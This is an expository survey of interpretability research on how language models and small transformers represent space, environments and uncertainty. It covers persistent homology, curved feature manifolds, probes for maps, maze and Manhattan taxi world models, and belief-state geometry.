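Betti numbers count the features present at a given scale: β₀ is the number of separate pieces, β₁ the number of independent loops and β₂ the number of enclosed cavities. Between scales 1 and 1.414, the square has β₀ = 1 and β₁ = 1. Loops that last over a wide range of scales are usually taken as structure and short-lived ones as noise. A loop of only four points can't last long, so it is hard to tell from noise. With twelve points evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the loop lasts from 0.52 to 1.73.

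Dirichlet energy was misleading for the squashed arrangement, but persistent homology shows that the arrangement's loop vanishes almost as soon as it appears. However, persistent homology can't distinguish the swapped arrangement from the correct one, because it doesn't use the labels. A ring in a latent space is therefore evidence for a ring-shaped environment only if someone also checks where each state sits.

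High-dimensional noise is a more practical problem. Suppose independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 disturbs each of the 2,880 components of gpt-oss-20b's hidden states. The squared distance between any two points then grows by about 2 × 2,880 × 0.1² = 57.6. The sides of the square become about 7.66 long and the diagonals about 7.72. Random variation between pairs is larger than this difference, so growing balls around the points will probably not reveal the ring, even though it is still there.

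Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023), in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, found that ordinary persistent homology and its existing refinements fail on noisy, high-dimensional data. They had more success when they connected each point to its nearest neighbours and measured distances using many paths through the resulting graph. Averaging hidden states over many prompts also reduces noise, but as Bassi and Tomar (2026) point out in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, the averages can lie along a neat curve even if the individual hidden states do not.

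### What topology can reveal about an environment

A latent space might exactly reproduce the floor plan of the three-by-three room from the small grid world, with neighbouring cells 1 apart. At scale 1, each of the four small squares between cells would then form a loop. All four loops vanish at 1.414, so the open floor has no lasting hole. With a wall in the middle cell, the ring around it also appears as a loop at scale 1, but it lasts until scale 2. A larger obstacle would leave a loop that lasts over a wider range of scales.

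Joining the edges of a grid changes its topology more. If an agent that walks off the right-hand edge comes back on the left, and one that walks off the top comes back at the bottom, the grid is a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Its Betti numbers are 1, 2 and 1, for one connected piece, two independent loops (one around each direction of travel) and one enclosed cavity. A sphere's Betti numbers are 1, 0 and 1. The middle number is 0 because every loop on a sphere can shrink to a point.

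Neuroscientists had this idea first. *Using persistent homology to reveal hidden information in neural data* (2015) explains that an impassable column in a rat's box makes the space the rat can move through ring-shaped, and that the firing patterns of the rat's neurons should reveal the hole. Earlier papers had recovered other features of an animal's surroundings this way.

The method has also worked on artificial networks that model a known physical system, although these were not language models. In *CHyLL* (2025), a network learned a continuous latent space for systems whose ordinary coordinates jump. For a system on a torus, persistent homology of the latent points gave Betti numbers of 1, 2, 1. For a Klein bottle, in which one pair of edges joins with a twist, it gave 1, 1, 0. However, software that counts loops modulo 2, a common default, would give 1, 2, 1 for both surfaces.

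Betti numbers leave out a lot that matters to an agent. They are the same for a small room and a large one and, like distances, they don't capture the direction of moves.

### Why a decodable quantity can lie on a curve

A linear probe can predict a quantity perfectly even when the points that encode it lie on a curve. On a spiral staircase, for example, the height of a step gives its number exactly, but the steps don't lie on a straight line, and two steps a full turn apart may be closer together than two steps half a turn apart. The probe needs only one direction along which the quantity grows steadily, so its score doesn't show how the points are arranged in the other directions.

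Modell and colleagues describe such curves mathematically and call them representation manifolds. They treat a feature, such as the year or the colour, as a set of values z with a distance d between them. They first assume that each value corresponds, continuously and one-to-one, to a direction v(z) in the latent space. For the sets they consider, this ensures that the directions have the same topology as the values, so a line becomes an unbroken curve and a circle becomes a closed loop, however bent.

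Geometry needs a further assumption, that for nearby values the cosine similarity of the directions is a function g of the squared distance, and that it falls as the distance grows. Since the vectors have length 1,

‖v(z) − v(z′)‖² = 2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0) d²

for small d. Each small step along the feature therefore becomes a step in the latent space that is √(−2g′(0)) times as long. Adding up the steps shows that lengths along the curve are proportional to lengths in the feature itself. Straight-line distances through the latent space need not be, which is another reason why a simple correlation can fail on a curved but faithful map.

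They tested this on the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small. The years lay along a curve in almost perfect order, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.97. Distances along the curve were not proportional to the number of years between points, because recent years were more spread out. They then replaced each year with the logarithm of 2019 minus the year, using 2019 because GPT-2 was released then, and the correlation between distances on this scale and distances along the curve reached 0.99. The logarithmic scale is plausible, but they chose it after the plain one had failed, and one can usually find a good fit by trying enough scales.

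Modell and colleagues measure distance along a curve by linking each point to its nearest neighbours and finding the shortest path through these links. This method is also fragile, because a single link between two turns of a spiral creates a short-circuit that can ruin the estimate. They often had to remove such links by hand.

#### How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of what a curve in latent space is useful for. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to work out how many characters the current line contains, how wide the lines are and whether the next word will fit, none of which the prompt states. When the researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, the model reliably predicted the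 breaks by the third line.

A linear probe predicted the current character count from the hidden states after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985, even though the model does not store the count along a straight line. The average hidden states for each count from 1 to 150 traced a twisting curve. Six components captured 95% of the variance in these averages, and the curve looked like a helix in the first three.

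According to Gurnee and colleagues, one of the curve's two advantages over a straight line is resolution. Fitting 150 distinguishable values on a line requires either very long vectors or very small gaps between values, whereas a curve can keep neighbouring counts apart with vectors of about equal length.

The other advantage is that the model can compare two curves by rotating one of them. An attention head compares vectors by multiplying them. If the count i and the line width k were single numbers, their product would keep growing with i, whether or not the line was about to end. If they are angles on a circle, the product is cos(θᵢ − θₖ), and a rotation by a fixed offset makes it peak when the count is slightly below the width. Some of the model's heads do this. In the residual stream, the probe directions for count and width never had a cosine similarity much above 0.25, but after one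 such head's transformation, the best-matching pairs were almost perfectly aligned. Several heads use different offsets, and together they give a precise estimate of the space left.

Near its end, the network represents the space remaining on the line and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. A boundary derived from averages ranked a true line break above a non-break 91% of the time.

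The model also uses the curve. The researchers replaced the average vector for the true count with the one for another count, in three early layers and at the last two tokens. Replacing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Removing this part from one early layer made the model worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on its predictions of other tokens.

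Packing many values into a few dimensions causes ringing, in which the similarity between two counts falls as they move apart, becomes negative, and then rises again. The same pattern appeared in a simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracted its nearest neighbours in the sequence and repelled the rest. Beyond a certain range, a larger latent distance doesn't mean a larger difference in the count.

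#### Other quantities

Some ordered quantities don't form such a clean curve. Bassi and Tomar looked for one in three open models from the Gemma and Qwen families. The average hidden states for column position in a table lay mostly along one dimension. The size of a number was also linearly decodable, with an R² of 0.54 to 0.69 on test data, but its average hidden states needed four or five components and showed no clear order.

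Their result for bracket nesting depth looks weaker than they suggest. One component explained over 90% of the variance, but in the example they show, depth 0 stood apart while depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical. A code that only distinguished inside from outside brackets would produce the same pattern.

In some models the curve straightens out with depth. In *Time in the Residual Stream*, Gupta and Shenk (2026) gave seven models scenarios with time horizons from one day to 500 years. They measured tortuosity, the length of the path through the average hidden states divided by the straight-line distance between its ends. Tortuosity was above 1.5 in early layers, fell close to 1 in the middle and rose slightly at the end. Position along a probe's direction followed the logarithm of the horizon, with an average R² above 0.90 in every model. At most depths, the resulting states were about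 equally natural whether steering followed a straight line or the fitted curve. Gupta and Shenk wrongly infer that a path with a tortuosity above 1 always contains loops. A right-angled bend with equal legs has a tortuosity of 1.41 and no loop.

### Persistent homology of language models

Persistent homology has had its clearest success on a small transformer trained on a task with a known shape. *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2026) trained networks on modular addition, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. With 197 numbers, the network first memorised its training examples and only much later learned to solve new ones. At that point, the persistence of the longest loop in the number embeddings rose from about 0.08 to between 0.20 and 0.25. When the researchers shuffled enough of the training labels to prevent generalisation, this signature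 disappeared. The total persistence of all loops also rose, so the embeddings did not form a single clean circle.

Ordinary text gives a less definite picture. In *Hidden Holes*, Fitz, Romero and Schneider (2024) treated the tokens of each sentence as a cloud of points and combined its Betti numbers into a score:

perforation = β₁ log 2 + β₂ log 3 + …

The score of the hidden states rose to the mid-teens during training in LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. In small transformers, it fell early and stayed below 2. Fitz and colleagues conclude that transformers produce something like solid balls. But a single ring scores only 0.69 and a torus 2.48, so a low score doesn't rule out the kind of simple structure that an environment might have.

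Persistent homology can also track change during training. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) measures the loops among four models' hidden states for 750 fixed prompts as the models are fine-tuned to be more helpful or harmless. Most of the change came early. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and training goal, it was more concentrated in the first third of training than would be expected if the checkpoints were randomly ordered. The loops kept changing after simpler measures, such as the centre and spread of the hidden states, had settled. This is evidence that training rearranges the latent space, but nobody knows what shape the hidden states for 750 assorted prompts should have.

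### Graphs of reasoning steps

Some researchers turn a model's reasoning into a graph instead of looking for holes in a cloud of points. In *Topology of Reasoning*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) had models solve mathematics problems and averaged the hidden states over each line of reasoning. They sorted these averages into 200 clusters with K-means, which assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre. Each cluster is a node in the graph, and an arrow runs from each line's cluster to the next line's cluster. One cluster contained multiplications, another contained additions, and a third contained lines beginning with "Wait".

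They compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model trained to reason at length, with its base model on three properties:

- Cycles are returns to an earlier node. The count for a problem is the number of repeat visits to its most revisited node, and the reasoning model averaged about five.
- The diameter is the longest of all the shortest paths between nodes, with each arrow weighted by the distance between cluster centres. It was larger for the reasoning model at every layer examined.
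- The small-world index is (C/C_random)/(L/L_random), where C measures how often a node's neighbours are also connected to each other and L is the average path length. It is high when a graph has tight clusters but short routes between them, and was about six times the base model's.

A model that adds, multiplies and adds again has completed a cycle, but its path encloses no hole, so these cycles are different from the loops of persistent homology. Length may also explain part of the difference, because reasoning models write many lines. If each line landed in a random cluster different from the previous one, a return would be more likely than not within 18 lines. More cycles also don't always mean higher accuracy. The 14B model produced a cycle on every problem in the hardest set, partly because it kept switching languages, but it was less accurate than the 32B model.

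The graph also depends on which layer and how many clusters the researchers choose. Diameters grew in deeper layers, and the small-world index dipped in the middle of the network. Changing the number of clusters would merge or split nodes, which can create or remove cycles even though the reasoning is the same.

In *The Shape of Reasoning*, Tan, Lee and colleagues (2025) converted reasoning steps into vectors with a separate text-embedding model, so their results describe the written text, not the hidden states of the model that wrote it. Topological features explained more of the variation in how closely the reasoning matched expert solutions than graph measures did, with an average R² of 0.236 against 0.064. After adjustment for the larger number of topological features, these figures fell to 0.112 and 0.032. They caution that a different embedding model, distance measure or way of dividing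 the text into steps could create or remove cycles even if the logic stayed the same.

A different definition of a node can turn a graph full of cycles into a tree. In *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing*, Hu, Cai and colleagues (2025) treated two histories as the same state if the model's future behaviour after them was nearly identical. They trained a tiny transformer on a sliding puzzle with 120 positions. By the end of training, the model's many starting paths merged into a few routes to the solution. The puzzle has many cycles, since each position has three neighbours. The tree describes the model's routes through the puzzle, so it doesn't show the puzzle's layout.

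### The missing test on agents

No published study appears to have used persistent homology to compare a language model agent's hidden states with the known layout of its environment. The reasoning graphs come from mathematics problems, which have no agreed map to compare them with. *TopoExplore* (2026) applies persistent homology to the states a reinforcement-learning agent has visited in known worlds, not to its hidden states. Loops in the visited states mark enclosed regions worth exploring. In 189 test worlds, where both methods found the goal, the agent found it 1.33 times as fast at the median as an agent using Go-Explore, an established method.

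For a direct test, researchers could collect a hidden state for each position of the agent in the three-by-three room, with and without a wall in the middle, and look for a loop that lasts only when the wall is there. But the wall also removes the middle position from the sample, so a latent space that merely copied the agent's coordinates would have a gap there even if the model represented nothing about the wall. Researchers would also need to analyze the open room with the middle position left out. If the loop lasts just as long in that case, the hole comes from the missing data point.

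## Maps learned in training: places, mazes and city streets

A model's weights can contain a map before the model reads its first observation. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a literal map of the world from Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta. They gave the models the names of almost 40,000 places and saved the hidden state at the last token of each name. The prompts contained no coordinates, so any information about a place's location had to come from training.

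### Places and dates

They then fitted a linear probe W by minimising

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²,

where each row of A is a hidden state and each row of Y is a place's latitude and longitude. The second term keeps the weights small, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise its training examples. They did the same for five other sets of names. The table shows how well the probes predicted names left out of the fitting, for the largest model (70 billion parameters).

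| Names | Number | Target | R², linear | R², non-linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | coordinates | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 29,997 | coordinates | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | coordinates | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | release date | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | publication date | 0.746 | 0.739 |

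A linear readout is enough, since non-linear probes hardly did better. The fit improved through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Asking for the coordinates in the prompt made almost no difference. The New York result is poor, probably because most of the names belong to obscure schools, churches and bridges.

A probe could get a high R² on the world places even if the network had no map. Suppose the network had one direction for each country, with no relation between the directions. The probe's own weights could supply the geography by mapping each direction to the coordinates of that country's centre. The probe would then put Lyon and Marseille at the same point in the middle of France, but that error is small enough on the scale of the world to leave R² high.

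Gurnee and Tegmark tested their probe on countries left out of its training data. Their error measure for a place is the share of other places whose predicted positions are closer to its true location than its own predicted position is, so guessing scores 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the probe was trained without any places in the same country. The probe put the missing countries in roughly the right direction but at the wrong coordinates. With whole New York boroughs left out, the error was 0.433, not far from guessing. They call the result weak evidence for a real map and note that a hierarchy of regional features could also produce it.

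A map that is really present in a model could still come from word associations. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) examined static word vectors, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it in text. Names of eastern places lay closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of western places lay closer to "ucla" and "purdue". Closeness to a single word of this kind correlated with a place's coordinates at up to 0.45, although none of these words refers to a coordinate.

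*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) offers a theory of why this works. If the chance that two names occur together depends on the distance between the places, the strongest directions in the vectors vary across the map like smooth waves, with the longest waves in the strongest directions. A weighted sum of a few of these waves can approximate latitude, which increases steadily from south to north. The theory explains how a map can get into the vectors and is not evidence that the map is missing. But it means that a high R² for coordinates is not evidence of anything more elaborate than word statistics.

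There is less evidence that the model uses the map. Gurnee and Tegmark fixed one neuron in the smallest Llama-2 model at a range of values, which changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. Switching off either of two location-sensitive neurons worsened some predictions, such as a town's climate code or the word "Europe" after "one of the tallest active volcanoes in".

For an agent, the bigger limitation is that this map is static. It contains the position of Marseille, but these experiments don't show that the model can update a traveller's position after a day's drive north. Gurnee and Tegmark describe such representations as only an ingredient of a dynamic causal world model. To test for a dynamic model, researchers need an environment where moves change the state.

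### Mazes

Small transformers trained on mazes get a list of the maze's connections in random order, then a start and a target, and have to write out the path one cell at a time. Each connection takes four tokens: a cell, an arrow, a neighbouring cell and a semicolon. The prompt therefore supplies the layout of the particular maze, and training can supply only what all mazes have in common, such as which cells lie next to each other. (Experiments in which a general-purpose model gets a printed grid belong with the grid-world agents.)

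Some of this common layout ends up in the weights. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) gave every cell its own token, so nothing in the input marked two cells as neighbours. After training, nearby cells had closer embeddings than distant ones, though this pattern held only over short distances.

To find the walls of a particular maze, they fitted a linear probe for each side of each cell. All the probes read the same hidden state, at the marker that opens the path, because that token comes after the full list of connections. In the best networks, the probes were right over 90% of the time, usually at the second layer. Some of those answers are the same for every maze, since the outer walls are always there. But always answering "wall" at the border and "open" everywhere else would be right only about 65% of the time on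 a six-by-six maze without loops, so a single vector evidently holds most of the maze.

A network that encoded the maze could still produce invalid paths, such as ones that went through walls. The best network reached the target in 99.2% of new six-by-six mazes, but only 84.0% of its paths were valid, so it reached the target by an invalid path in at least 15% of the mazes. Some other networks solved mazes well even though no linear probe could recover the walls. The most accurate solver was also the network from which probes could best decode the maze, and solving and decoding improved at the same points in training. This suggests a link between the two but does not show that one causes the other.

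#### Switching connections on and off

The causal evidence came from *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024), which studied two six-layer networks called Stan and Terry. Stan solved 96.6% of mazes and Terry 94.3%. They differ mainly in how they represent a token's position. Stan uses a separate learned vector for each position, while Terry uses rotary embeddings, which encode the distance between tokens.

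In both networks, attention heads in the first layer gather each connection's two cells at the semicolon that follows them, by attending to the tokens one and three positions back. Three of Stan's eight heads do this, as do all four of Terry's. In Stan, one of the three attends mostly to cells that would be white on a chessboard, and the other two mostly to cells that would be black. Neighbouring cells have opposite colours, so together the heads can pick up both ends of every connection.

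Spies and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on the hidden states after this layer. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large dictionary. Replacing the hidden states with the rebuilt ones left the networks' behaviour unchanged. In Terry, one feature per connection was enough to tell whether that connection was in the maze. In Stan, this took two features, one specific to the connection and a general one that appeared with every connection. Earlier attempts to edit such networks along a probe's direction may have failed because the edits also disturbed the general feature.

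To add a connection, the researchers set its feature at every semicolon to the highest value they had observed. To remove one, they set its feature to zero. An edit counted as a success if the network then produced the right path for the altered maze. Adding connections worked better than removing them. In Stan, additions succeeded in 35% of cases and removals never did.

Stan's failed removals are weak evidence about the features, though, because testing a removal required a maze with one more connection than usual, and Stan could not handle lists longer than those in its training data. Therefore, only Terry's results are evidence for an asymmetry. Spies and colleagues suggest that the networks respond more to the presence of a connection than to its absence. Another possibility is that later layers could read the connection again from its two cell tokens, which remain in the prompt after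 the feature is removed. Nobody seems to have tested this.

Switching on an extra connection inside Stan's network sometimes led to a correct path, although adding the same connection to the prompt would have made Stan fail. The maze's format also matters for large models. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini-2.5-Flash, reasoning step by step, solved 80–86% of small mazes given as lists of connections and only 16–34% of those drawn as grids.

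### Taxi rides through Manhattan

When the city is fixed, a network could store the whole street plan in its weights. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned Manhattan into a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets and trained transformers on routes through it. Each route consists of an origin, a destination, and a list of compass directions such as N, NE and W. The network has to predict the next direction without being given a map. The data were based on real taxi records, but the routes were artificial. One network trained on shortest paths, another on shortest paths with random changes to the street lengths, and a third on random walks.

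All three networks did very well by ordinary measures. For new pairs of origin and destination, 96% to 99% of their routes were valid, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-paths network were the shortest possible. A linear probe on the last layer identified the current intersection correctly in 91% to 99% of cases.

Making legal moves is weak evidence that a model tracks the board, as Vafa and colleagues show with a simplified Connect-4. Players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each, and the game ends only when every column is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

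#### Same state, same continuations

Their stricter test uses the Myhill-Nerode theorem about formal languages. Two histories lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are legal after both. For a taxi, the state is the current intersection and the destination. If two rides with the same destination reach the same corner, one by going north then east and the other by going east then north, the same moves must be legal for the rest of both rides.

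The compression score tests pairs of routes that end in the same state. The network generates 30 complete continuations of one route. The pair scores zero if the network gives any move in those continuations a probability below 1% when they follow the other route.

The distinction scores use pairs of routes that end in different states, where some continuations are legal after one route but not the other. Recall is the share of these differences that the network's predictions reproduce, and precision is the share of predicted differences that are real.

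| Training routes | Probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid with 1% detours | Valid with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The last two columns come from a test in which the researchers sometimes overrode the network's choice of turn. At each move, with the given probability, they replaced it with a random legal turn that still left a way to reach the destination. Forcing one turn in a hundred made the shortest-paths network fail almost a third of its rides. The random-walk network did far better, completing 51% of its rides even when the researchers forced its least likely legal turn three times out of four.

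Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that the routes imply. Their program traced 6,400 rides, used real streets wherever it could, and added a new street only when a ride made an illegal move. Even for the random-walk network, the resulting map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above others. As a control, they randomly corrupted correct rides at the network's error rate. The map drawn from those rides was much closer to the real one, which suggests that the network's errors were not just random.

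The Othello results fit the same pattern. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression, and the one trained on tournament games scored 0.00. In a third test, GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle whose clues fixed the answer. Its compression score was still 0.21, because it often judged the same further clue differently after two equivalent sets of clues.

#### Accurate probes, incoherent maps

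A probe tests states one at a time, so it can label every intersection correctly even if the hidden states contain nothing about which intersection comes next. Correct labels therefore don't show that the network's map is coherent, because coherence depends on how the states connect.

Average accuracy per move also obscures how often a whole ride contains an error. If each move is legal with probability 0.99, independently of the rest, a ride of 50 moves is entirely legal only about 60% of the time. The compression test is stricter. Thirty continuations of 50 moves contain 1,500 moves, and if each passes independently with probability 0.999, the whole set passes only 22% of the time. A network that is nearly always right can therefore get a low compression score, and we can't tell from the score alone whether the error is in the map or in keeping track of a position on it.

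### Inside the random-walk network

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the hidden states of the random-walk network and concluded that its map is good. For each of the 4,516 intersections, they averaged the hidden states of rides passing through it and subtracted the overall average, which gave one direction per intersection. At layer 18, they could identify a ride's current intersection by comparing its hidden state with these directions, with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

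The network also uses this information. The researchers chose rides that were one move from the goal, subtracted the direction for the current intersection, and added the direction for another intersection one move from the goal. The network then chose the correct move for the new position in 93% of 200 cases. Without the edit it never chose that move, and with the directions of random intersections it did so in 8% of cases.

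They tested the streets with one linear probe for each of the eight compass directions. Each probe uses the hidden state to predict which intersection the taxi would reach by moving that way, whether or not it does. On intersections missing from their training data, the probes were right 89.2% of the time, compared with 0.03% for shuffled labels. They also inserted the hidden-state direction for an intersection into an otherwise averaged prompt, then fed in a legal move. For 76.6% of streets, the hidden-state direction that grew most was the one for the correct next intersection. An encoding of where each move leads is much closer to a model of how the environment changes than a map of latitudes is, because it represents the results of actions.

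The latent space only partly matches the shape of Manhattan. A linear probe recovers an intersection's latitude and longitude with an R² of 0.988, compared with 0.534 and 0.474 for an untrained network. But the intersections group mainly by their legal moves. By a measure of shared information, clusters of the directions match the sets of legal moves about three times as well as they match areas of the city. Two intersections at opposite ends of the island can be close together in the latent space if both allow only moves north and east.

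This arrangement limits the effect of the network's mistakes about its position. The 4,516 directions lie mostly in a small part of the latent space, with 90% of their variance in 244 dimensions, so they overlap and the network sometimes mistakes one corner for another. If both corners have the same legal moves, its next move is still legal, and it can often recover its position from the hidden states of earlier moves.

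#### Where the errors come from

According to Beckmann and colleagues, the failures occur because the model loses track of the taxi's position, not because its map is wrong. The rides behind the impossible streets start a median of 32 moves from the goal, compared with 9 for training rides. Of the illegal moves, 57.4% occur in states where the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go, though such states make up only 0.1% of training-like rides and 5.4% of the test rides. In these states, the signal for the true intersection is weak, and overlapping directions can mask it.

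They explain the compression score in a similar way. In all 146 pairs of routes, the hidden states at the end of both routes indicated the correct shared intersection, even in the 94 pairs that failed the test. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. The pairs therefore fail somewhere along the continuation, after the two routes meet. The score can also be misleadingly high. Early in the training of a similar network, it reached 0.404 although only 1.8% of the rides stayed on real streets, because both routes led to the same wrong predictions.

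To test whether lost positions cause these failures, the researchers added the correct intersection's direction after every move. The share of test rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, success under heavy forced detours from 63.1% to 71.9%, and compression from 0.524 to 0.691. This supports the explanation, but about two thirds of the gap to a perfect score remained for compression and three quarters for detours. A stronger correction might close more of the gap, or there may be other faults.

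Part of the disagreement is over definitions. Vafa and colleagues count a map as recovered only if the network's output allows exactly the legal routes, and by that standard the random-walk network fails whatever its hidden states contain. The network easily meets a weaker standard, which requires only that researchers can decode the information and change the next move by editing it. The stricter standard matters more for someone who wants to rely on the network for directions.

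### The routes matter more than the network

The defence does not apply to the networks trained on shortest paths, whose maps really are poor. The table compares five networks. It counts an intersection as readable if the readout identifies it at least 90% of the time, and as editable if the edit succeeds in moving the taxi to that new position more than half the time.

| Training | Readable intersections | Editable intersections | Streets read correctly | Detour success | Compression |
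|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% | 0.0% | 0.10 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% | 0.2% | 0.05 |
| Random walks, large network | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% | 63.1% | 0.52 |
| Random walks, small network | 99.7% | 88.5% | 81.9% | 77.5% | 0.52 |
| Random walks, small network, next-latent training | 99.9% | 87.1% | 94.8% | 78.5% | 0.56 |

The 12.7% is far below the 91% that Vafa and colleagues' probe achieved on the same shortest-paths network, partly because the readouts differed. Beckmann and colleagues compared two readouts directly on that network and found that a fitted linear probe identified the intersection correctly 92.3% of the time, while simple averages did so 53.9% of the time. But edits along the probe's directions succeeded in 20.5% of cases, compared with 35.5% for the averages.

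Shortest paths rarely take a detour, so they leave out most of the ways of reaching an intersection, much as tournament games leave out most positions in Othello. Quantity of data can't explain the gap between the networks, because the noisy-shortest-paths network processed about 8.4 billion tokens in training, against about 4.7 billion for the bigger random-walk network, which was the same size.

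The training objective may be at fault as well. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, point out that a transformer can look back at any earlier token whenever it needs to. Ordinary training therefore puts no pressure on it to condense the route so far into a single up-to-date state. Their method adds a small network that must predict the transformer's next final-layer hidden state from the current one and the next token:

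h_t, x_{t+1} → h_{t+1}.

They prove that if these predictions and the next-token predictions are both perfect, h_t must contain everything in the history that matters for the future. For a taxi, that would be its current intersection and its destination, whatever route it took to reach that intersection.

On random walks, the extra objective had its clearest effect on the streets, raising the share read correctly from 81.9% to 94.8%. This is expected, since a street determines which intersection follows a move. During difficult rides, the small network's hidden states pointed to the wrong intersection in 0.24% of steps, down from 0.56%. The network's behaviour changed much less, with compression rising from 0.52 to 0.56.

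A related approach trains a network to predict several tokens at once. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) applies it to the shortest-paths data, where the maps are worst, and reports better compression and more rides that succeed when turns are forced at a rate of 1%. This is a milder test than the 10% rate, at which the original networks failed on more than nine rides in ten.

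## How uncertainty about the state is laid out

The taxi networks had to track one definite intersection, because the moves in a ride determine where the taxi is. An agent that sees only part of its environment often can't determine the state exactly. At best, it can work out a belief state, which gives a probability for each environment state. Theory describes how a good predictor's belief states should be arranged in latent space, and researchers have found this arrangement in small transformers. The evidence in large pretrained models is less consistent.

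### Two rooms and a sensor

Suppose a robot is in room A or room B, with even odds, and a sensor names the right room 80% of the time. The sensor reads A. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each room by the chance of that reading there, then rescales:

P(A) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80.

Now the robot has a 10% chance of changing rooms, which lowers the probability of A to 0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.74. A second reading of A raises it to

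(0.74 × 0.8) / (0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2) ≈ 0.92.

If the second reading had been B, the probability of A would have dropped to about 0.42. With the same two readings in the opposite order, it would have been 0.58. Recent readings carry more weight, so counting the readings is not enough to work out the probability.

This set-up is a hidden Markov model: a process moves between states at random, and an observer sees only symbols that depend on those states. (The word "hidden" refers to the environment state here and has nothing to do with a network's hidden states.) For each symbol x, a matrix T^(x) gives the probability, from each state i, of producing x and ending up in state j. If the row vector η holds the current belief, the belief after x is

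η′ = η T^(x) / (η T^(x) **1**),

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the reading A, the matrix has the rows (0.72, 0.08) and (0.02, 0.18). Starting from (0.5, 0.5), the formula gives (0.74, 0.26), which covers the reading and the possible change of room in one step.

If two histories lead to the same belief, each possible future has the same probability after either history. This is the probabilistic version of the test Vafa and colleagues applied to taxi routes, where two routes to the same state must allow the same continuations.

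### The triangle and the fractal

If the environment can be in one of two states, A or B, a belief about its state is a single number, the probability of A. The possible beliefs lie on a line segment between certainty of A and certainty of B. With three states, the probabilities must add up to 1, which leaves two free numbers, and none can be negative, so the possible beliefs fill a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre gives each state a probability of one third. With four states the beliefs fill a tetrahedron, and with n states they fill a shape with n − 1 dimensions, called a simplex.

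The triangle's corners are equally far apart whether or not the agent can move directly between the states they represent, so the distances between them don't show how the environment is laid out. The moves and observations determine only which points inside the triangle the beliefs can reach.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a process called Mess3, for which these points form an intricate pattern. Mess3 has three states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other states with probability 0.05. It then produces the token that matches its new state 85% of the time. By the formula above, an observer who is certain the state is B and then sees the token A should assign a probability of about 37% to state A, 59% to B and 3% to C.

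Each token maps the triangle to a smaller, distorted copy shifted towards one corner. The next token does the same to each copy. After many tokens, the reachable beliefs form a fractal of copies within copies, which one can calculate without training a network.

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next token of this process. They then fitted a linear regression b ≈ Wa + c, where a is a 64-component hidden state from the last layer and b is the exact belief for the same input. The projected hidden states reproduced the fractal, which emerged gradually during training. The fractal also appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and plotted the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle, so the method doesn't produce fractals by itself.

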